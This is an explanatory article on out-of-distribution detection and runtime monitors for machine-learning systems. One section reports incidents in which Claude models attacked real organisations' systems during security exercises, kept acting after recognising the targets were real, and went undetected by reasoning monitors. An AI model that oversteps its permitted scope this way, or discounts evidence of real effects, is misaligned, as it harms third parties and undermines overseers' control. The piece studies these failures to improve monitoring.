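Generative models learn how probable an input is under the training distribution. This seems closer to the goal but isn't enough, as a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows. Familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones are from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is *e*^(2*x* − 2). A test for low density would reject −3 because it is rare among familiar inputs. But the ratio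 there is *e*^−8, so −3 is about 3,000 times as probable under the familiar curve as under the unfamiliar one.

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that some generative models assign higher likelihood to abnormal inputs than to normal ones. Li and colleagues found that an image generator trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from another collection but failed badly on close-ups of textures. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, agree that low density is a bad test and defend the likelihood ratio as the principled one. That fits the Neyman–Pearson result, but using the ratio still requires choosing a stand-in for the unfamiliar distribution.

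### Near misses, and what theory allows

The results depend heavily on the choice of unfamiliar images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) collects 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that turned out to show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a small fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. With a strong classifier and the best of 21 detectors for each collection, the FPR@95 was 1.2% on photographs of plants, 16.9% on NINCO (a hand-checked set of new classes) and 65.0% on the 655 ImageNet pictures.

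The best AUROC was 84.2% on the new images and 83.3% on an older collection, but the best FPR@95 on the older collection was 48.2%, which shows why one should look at more than AUROC. All three figures are optimistic because the best detector was picked after the results were known. On the other hand, the new benchmark consists of images that had already fooled people, so it tests near misses and provides little evidence of how often a system would miss ordinary unfamiliar inputs.

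Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to written labels. Such a model can reject an image that matches the name of some other object better than the name of any known class. The best practical version used a language model to list about 20 close relatives of each known class, and it accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar classes, the figure fell to 6.0%. The model could recognise most of the unfamiliar objects when given their names, but this does not help with objects that nobody thought to name.

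Theorists have studied whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) proved that this is impossible in several settings and gave conditions under which it is possible. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that it isn't enough for familiar and unfamiliar inputs to occupy separate regions. No matter how many familiar examples an algorithm has seen, the gaps between them could belong to either region.

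Learning becomes possible if a known minimum distance separates the two regions. The algorithm can then accept everything within that distance of a training example, because no unfamiliar input can be that close. As examples accumulate, it wrongly rejects fewer familiar inputs. The dogs that landed among the cats had no such separation, but Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on many benchmarks because the data have convenient properties of this sort.

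### How many alarms are real

AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, even though that affects how useful an alarm is. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and also reported a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs raises false alarms on 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 inputs. If the detector misses 60% of the novel inputs, a somewhat lower rate than the average for MSP in Li and colleagues' tests, it catches 40, so only about one alarm in thirteen is real. Even a detector that caught all 100 novel inputs would raise nearly five false alarms for each one. For half the alarms to be real with 40 catches, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.4%, but moving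 the threshold that far would let more novel inputs through. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs were novel, the original threshold would give about 500 false alarms and 4 catches.

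## When detecting unfamiliar inputs does not detect failures

Even a detector that never missed a novel input and never raised a false alarm would let many failures through, because a model can also be wrong about familiar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, apply this point to runtime monitors, components that reject a model's unsafe outputs while the system is in use. Researchers often test monitors on how well they reject OOD inputs, but the operator of a surgical robot needs to know which outputs are wrong. Guérin and colleagues therefore define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs it gets right,

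scope(*f*) = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = the correct answer for *x* },

and call every other input out-of-model-scope (OMS). Two networks trained on the same photographs make different mistakes, so they have different scopes, although the same inputs are OOD for both.

Familiarity and correctness can combine in four ways. These examples are for a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
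|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled as something else |
| Unfamiliar input | A heavily brightened cat, still labelled "cat" | A dinosaur, which has no correct label among the ten |

A perfect OOD detector and a perfect OMS monitor both reject the dinosaur, but the OOD detector also rejects the brightened cat, while the OMS monitor also rejects the frog. Rejecting the cat only discards a correct answer, but accepting the frog's label passes an error to the rest of the system.

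The brightened images also show how vague "out-of-distribution" can be. The network classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as Guérin and colleagues increased the brightness in three steps. These figures don't show where the images leave the training distribution. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped.

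OMS avoids this problem, but only a tester who has the correct labels can apply its definition, because a running system doesn't have them. OMS is therefore a better way to evaluate monitors but doesn't provide a new way to build them. Testers can use it to evaluate most existing OOD detectors without changing the detectors.

### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues trained networks on three image collections and paired each collection with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images. With two network architectures, this made 54 tests. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image, then counted how many of the network's errors the detector rejected.

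New classes are the easiest case for such a detector, because every answer to an image from a new class is wrong. Even so, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the tests with new classes. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The 93% figure is also generous, because it depends on how many novel images the testers include. If a network is right on 93.7% of familiar inputs and half of all inputs are novel, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the network's errors. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, the network makes about 624 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on novel ones, so the same detector catches only 14%.

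The choice of test also changed which of six real monitors looked best. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects inputs whose features fall outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching OOD images. Guérin and colleagues improved it slightly by leaving out the training images that the network itself had misclassified (127 of 50,000 for one network). On average, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and precision stayed at 68%.

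### Three monitors on a landing approach

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three kinds of monitor on a network that draws a box around the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the network drew no box, an extra box, or one that matched the true box too loosely.

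The first monitor checked operating conditions. It compared the aircraft's position and angle with the range of approaches for which the system was designed. An OOD monitor measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected values that were extreme by the standard of the training images. After the network had run, an OMS monitor compared its internal features with boxes fitted to the features of correct detections. All figures below are shares of the whole test set:

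| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

When Dario and colleagues added the monitors one after another, the check on operating conditions caught errors in 4.6% of images, the OOD monitor in another 2.8%, and the OMS monitor in another 2.3%. They conclude that the three complement each other, and each caught errors the others missed.

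However, the monitors together rejected 40.8% of all images, and 17.7% of the images they accepted were still errors, compared with 20.2% with no monitor. The errors they caught amounted to 9.7% of all images, not far above the 8.2% expected from rejecting the same number of images at random. Errors made up 22% of the images rejected by the operating-conditions monitor and 21% of those rejected by the OOD monitor, hardly more than the 20.2% in the whole test set. Only the OMS monitor, which was designed to find errors, did much better than chance on these ordinary test images, with errors making up 38% of the images it rejected.

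Corrupted images reversed the result. Under the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. In heavy fog, the network failed on 29.3% of images. The OOD monitor cut the remaining errors to 1.2%, but it also rejected about 94% of the images that the network had handled correctly. With a medium level of frosted blur, the network failed on 38.6% of images and the OOD monitor caught errors on only 6.0%, perhaps because this blur changes the four measured properties very little. Dario and colleagues judge that monitors with this many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical use.

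### Testing against threats that the testers know

A researcher can measure a monitor only on failures that someone has thought to produce. Noise, fog and blur, for example, come from a standard list of corruptions. Tests of open set recognition have the same limitation. Scheirer's group used known classes held out of training, and Bendale and Boult accepted that nobody can tune a threshold over unknown unknowns.

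The type of failure chosen can make the task easy. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a monitor that checks whether a network's internal features include the runway structure its predictions rely on. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of 512 features. For the bad inputs, however, they had cropped the images so that all four corners of the runway lay outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor can usually tell whether a runway is in view. It is weak evidence about subtler failures. (Valentin and colleagues also use "out-of-model-scope" differently, for inputs that lack the relevant features, whether or not the answer is wrong.)

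A working monitor also needs a threshold, which an AUROC does not supply. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much it matters whether the person setting the threshold has examples of the coming threat. They took 24 monitors and nine threats of the same kinds that Guérin and colleagues had used. For each pair, they set the threshold on four different collections of data:

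- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat itself
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

They then measured how well the monitor separated errors from correct answers on fresh familiar images and fresh examples of the one threat.

Dang and colleagues found that thresholds worked best when set with examples of the threat itself. When those were missing, examples of the other eight threats did not make up for them. Even with the better tuning method for each collection, they made the threshold worse on one measure of overall performance and made no significant difference on another. Adding the other eight also hurt when examples of the right threat were available. In the case the researchers examined closely, the mixture contained both strange images that the network classified correctly and nearly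 normal ones that it got wrong, so the scores for correct and incorrect answers spread out and overlapped. They recommend using only familiar data when the threat is unknown.

This is a problem for much of the published evidence. Dang and colleagues point out that researchers who tune a monitor on half of a test set and report results on the other half are assuming advance knowledge of the threat. The runway study set its OOD thresholds from training data alone, but its monitor rejected 19.1% of the ordinary test images. If the thresholds cut off the most extreme 1% at each end, as in Dario and colleagues' example, checks on four properties should have flagged at most 8% of images like those in training. The test images showed other runways, and some were from outside the intended approach path, so even the "familiar" data differed from the training data.

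### When a model has seen almost everything

A twig is clearly new to an insect classifier, but large language models train on so much text that few inputs are unlike all of it. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, distinguishes what a system can represent from what its designers know and from everything that is possible. His insect classifier could represent little more than its 54 classes. He suggests that what a large language model can represent is nearly identical to what people know, though its knowledge may be unreliable. This should help with detection, because a model with richer features can better separate new objects from familiar ones. But it also means that the remaining surprises will often be new combinations of familiar things.

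Dietterich's work on image classifiers suggests that detectors are poor at noticing unfamiliar features. He blurred the main object in photographs and recorded which of a network's features changed. The scores of novel objects depended mostly on features that respond to familiar patterns. A novel object gets a low score because it activates few of those features, and the network has no feature for what is strange about it. An elephant with wings would therefore pass as an elephant, while an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree might set off a false alarm.

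For language models, it is easier to test whether they decline to answer when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, found that all but three of the models it examined were more likely to answer its hard factual questions incorrectly than correctly. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly. A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The firm also lists accuracy and a net score that penalises wrong guesses.

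These are known unknowns, because each question identifies the missing fact and the model only has to detect that it lacks the answer. But an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can face a situation where nobody has asked the relevant question.

### Evidence noticed and discounted

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic was investigating the models' alignment, so treating the incidents as a case of novelty detection is an interpretation. They are informative here because the researchers measured whether a model could recognise that its surroundings were real separately from whether it then stopped.

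The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took the outputs the model had received from the systems around it and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified about 1% as coming from real systems, described 72% as part of a simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

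That comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic asked the copies directly. But the researchers also replayed the incident, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to a harmful plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900 and later stayed near zero for a long stretch, even though the evidence of possible real effects had become stronger.

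Recognising the evidence did not reliably change what the model did either. When the researchers added signs at one decision point that the target was real, the model said so in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of replays. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it.

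A second model used as a monitor can make the same mistake as the model it monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours. However, Anthropic ran both tests after the incidents, when it knew what to look for.

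The failure was only partly unknown to the designers. Anthropic had already reported milder cases of biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, but it had never tested them on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Its pre-release tests now include such a case, which makes it a known unknown, and Anthropic thinks other gaps are likely to remain.

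### Measures that do not rely on spotting the new input

Some changes are easier to detect in a group of inputs than in a single one. In his presidential address, Dietterich described change-point detection, which compares the latest *k* inputs with the *k* before them and checks for a statistical difference. This can reveal a dirty camera or a change of season, but only after a delay of up to *k* inputs, and it is little help in detecting a single strange object.

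Near misses are another source of warning. In the simplest kind, a system enters the safety margin around a known hazard and no harm follows. Dietterich's 2024 talk adds a kind that would not show up in ordinary logs. For example, a self-driving car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside. The car records that it kept its distance, but it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. Finding such cases is harder than checking a log because engineers have to model what would have happened otherwise, but it lets them learn from a hazard before it injures anyone.

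People then have to look for these events and report them. Dietterich notes that organisations with good safety records treat anomalies as symptoms of a fault in the system. Anthropic's first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 records and missed a fourth incident, which came to light in August while staff were gathering material for an outside investigation. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

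A monitor also needs a safe fallback for when it rejects an output. A person can take their time examining a rejected insect, but an aircraft on approach needs another source of guidance within seconds, or a pilot who can take over. A monitor that rejects four images in ten would trigger that fallback constantly.

Having several methods for the same task can help here. Dietterich's example is SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers for logic puzzles. It solved 92% of 1,490 puzzles within the time limit, while the best single solver solved 80%. However, a group of image classifiers can't check its answer the way a solver can check whether it has found a solution.

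Finally, engineers can limit what a system can do when it is wrong. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This isolation does not depend on the model detecting anything, but in these incidents the isolation itself failed.
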